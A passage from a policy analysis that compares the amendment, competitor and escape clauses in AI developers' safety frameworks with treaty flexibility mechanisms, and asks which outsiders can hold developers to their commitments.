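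The last column is not quite comparable with the other two, because it codes a single decision by Anthropic, while they code clauses that set the least it must do. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length, but readers cannot count on a long explanation next time.

Two coders could easily disagree on two of the answers. One is whether Anthropic offered compensation for loosening its commitments in version 3.0, and who set it. That version also added the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which GovAI describes as compensation for the changes. In trade, exporting countries could reject inadequate compensation and retaliate, while Anthropic decided both what to give up and what to offer in return. "None" would ignore the new duties and "set by others" would be false, so the sheet needs the middle answer, for compensation that the developer sets itself.

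The other difficult answer is the notice period for OpenAI's clause. The framework requires the company to acknowledge an adjustment publicly but does not specify when. OpenAI's own summary of the clause lists the public acknowledgment among several steps it "would first" take, so a coder who used the summary would record advance notice. Under the rule in Barbara Koremenos's treaty project, coders use the text itself and would record "silent". That is the safer choice here because the summary is not part of the framework.

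The bottom row contains the most important answer. Anthropic's amendment clause has an approval rule and a public log, but it guarantees nothing about what the next version will contain. OpenAI's competitor clause has stricter conditions, but OpenAI could rewrite that clause under its general power to amend. A company with several ways to loosen a requirement only has to meet the conditions of the easiest one. Coders should therefore record every route and identify the least demanding, instead of averaging the answers.

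### Why a yes-or-no code can fail

The Responsible Scaling Policy, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework all contain some flexibility, so a coder who records only whether flexibility is present can't distinguish them. Recording the deadline for publishing a change does distinguish them, because it differs in each framework.

Coding whether a framework has any flexibility would produce a "yes" in nearly every case, because a company can usually rewrite its own text even if the text does not mention amendment. The code could therefore explain little about why frameworks differ. Treaties vary a little on this measure, since 4% of the agreements in Koremenos's sample have no flexibility of any kind.

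Narrower yes-or-no questions can still be useful. For example, asking about a competitor clause distinguishes the Frontier Governance Framework, which has none, from the other two. But the same question can't distinguish between generations of Anthropic's policy, since all of them have had one.

| Version | Competitor clause? | What the evidence must show | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
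| 1.0 (2023) | Yes | An extreme emergency, before Anthropic may loosen its restrictions | The restrictions stay |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Yes | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, before Anthropic may loosen its own | The safeguards stay |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Yes | A clear lead, or strong safeguards at every relevant rival, before Anthropic must delay | No duty to delay |

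The answer in the last column reversed in February 2026. Until then, the strict rule stayed in place when there was doubt about rivals, but now Anthropic can proceed in that case. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. The company used to start with a high level of safeguards and could lower it, whereas it now starts with a lower level and raises it if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Since the evidence will often be unclear, the answer in that column will often determine whether the strict rule applies. Coding all three versions as "yes" would not show this change.

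The reversal also means that the current commitments on rivals, in Appendix A, are no longer an escape clause. An escape clause suspends a duty that already applies, while under Appendix A the duty to delay begins only in certain circumstances. Treaties do something similar with rules on entry into force, such as the Kyoto Protocol's emissions threshold. Helfer includes these rules among the flexibility mechanisms.

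A depositary could verify the Kyoto Protocol's condition for entry into force by counting ratifications and adding up emissions, whereas Anthropic has to estimate how well its rivals protect their models. One of Anthropic's duties to delay can also lapse if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. None of the eight categories would have led a coder to this comparison, which is a good reason to record a clause's features before choosing a label for it.

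### Do the explanations carry over?

Even where a treaty label fits a framework, the theory that explains the clause in treaties may not apply. Treaty theory assumes that flexibility has drawbacks for the state that wants it, because its partners can refuse to sign a very loose agreement or retaliate against abuse. A developer can publish a framework that nobody else has signed, and no partner is released from its obligations if the developer breaks its commitments.

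Only one of the Rational Design project's three conjectures about flexibility, the one about uncertainty, has an obvious counterpart in a developer's framework. The other two, about dividing the gains and about the number of parties, do not apply to a text with a single author. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need, which is a good reason to leave room for change. States have such reasons too, but they get less flexibility than they want because they have to bargain for it. A developer does not have to bargain, so uncertainty cannot explain why it accepts any limits.

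One reply is that regulators, customers, staff and rivals can act as partners, because they can penalize the company for a change even though they cannot veto it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relaxing a safeguard is worth 10 to a company, and that it would lose 40 in sales, staff and goodwill if outsiders found out and reacted. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected loss is 8 and the company relaxes the safeguard. At 25% the expected loss equals the gain, and above that the company keeps the safeguard.

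On this view, disclosure partly serves the function that consent serves in a treaty, because it makes a reaction more likely. It matters most for waivers, which outsiders might otherwise never discover. Outsiders can see an amendment as soon as the company publishes the new text, but it is unclear whether enough of them will care.

**Regulators** have the most formal power, but mainly over the documents that developers write for them. For example, when OpenAI (2026) announced the framework it wrote for regulators, it said the document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework's approach. The two frameworks cover much of the same subject matter, but only the one for regulators requires OpenAI to give public reasons for material changes.

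That comparison is useful because it holds the company constant, but it covers only one company and shows an effect on disclosure, not on how strict the safeguards are.

Investors also have legal backing. Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October 2026 the company warned that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its research until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened.

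Investors can thus get information that readers of the safety policy do not, but they may not want the company to be cautious. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the risks the company lists for investors include the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company that treats reputation as a business risk has some reason to avoid breaking a public promise, though perhaps not enough to outweigh losing its lead.

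**Customers** could take their business elsewhere, but there is little evidence that they do this because of safety frameworks. Amodei, who believes strongly in such pressure, says only that customers "sometimes" exert it. A large customer may also want fewer restrictions.

Staff can catch an unannounced exception more easily than most treaty partners can. Many Anthropic employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, and employees can report suspected violations anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

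Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that recruits have changed the whole industry. He writes that many chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is plausible, since developers compete hard for the same researchers. But he is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures, and his account is about companies adopting good practices, not being punished for dropping one.

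Version 3.0 is a closer test of what staff can do. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's defense of the change, a reader recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and had invited him to hold the company to it. The company dropped its central promise anyway, which shows that the employees' assurances did not bind it. The episode doesn't prove that employees were powerless, because many may have agreed with the change, as Karnofsky did.

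Rivals can do something that resembles retaliation. OpenAI's competitor clause amounts to a warning that OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company fails to match them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, such a warning can keep both sides cooperating. For this to work, the rival has to notice the warning, believe it and expect to be worse off if OpenAI carries it out.

None of these conditions is certain. A rival that cares little about safety would lose little if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, and the clause obliges OpenAI to remain more protective anyway. Weaker safeguards put everyone at risk, whereas a retaliatory tariff falls mainly on exporters in the offending country, though consumers at home pay for it too. GovAI was concerned that other developers would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That response by rivals would spread the behavior that retaliation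 is meant to deter.

Developers could become partners in the ordinary sense by making an agreement with each other. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading developers, supported by government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. Companies negotiating an agreement could refuse its terms, attach reservations and later withdraw. The treaty categories would then apply to it much as they do to treaties between states.

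### An audience instead of a partner

Research on derogations offers a better starting point for developer frameworks than research on trade, because other states rarely retaliate against a derogation. Hafner-Burton and colleagues saw derogations as signals to voters and judges at home. If developers behave similarly, they should explain exceptions most fully where an institution can act on the explanation. OpenAI's pair of frameworks fits this prediction, but one pair is far too little to confirm it.

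GovAI's response to version 3.0 also fits the idea that a notice can persuade its audience. Its reviewers reacted rather negatively at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause, but they became more positive after studying the reasons and the new reporting duties. In the invented example, a good explanation would reduce the loss of 40 even as publicity made a reaction more likely, so a company can gain by disclosing a change it can defend.

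The same reviewers were less troubled by the lost commitment because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. A company loses little by abandoning a promise that its audience already doubted. To estimate how much a change harms a company's reputation, a coder would need to know what people believed beforehand, which can't be learned from the framework's text.

Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its commitment to do so. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the pause in an essay that also proposed legislation for frontier AI. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down unless the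 whole industry did.

The pause may have come from conviction, concern for the company's reputation or a wish to influence legislation. Treaty theory explains why parties limit one another's freedom to loosen a rule, but it explains much less about why an author would tighten its own rule when nobody can make it do so. Anthropic can also end the pause without anyone else's consent.
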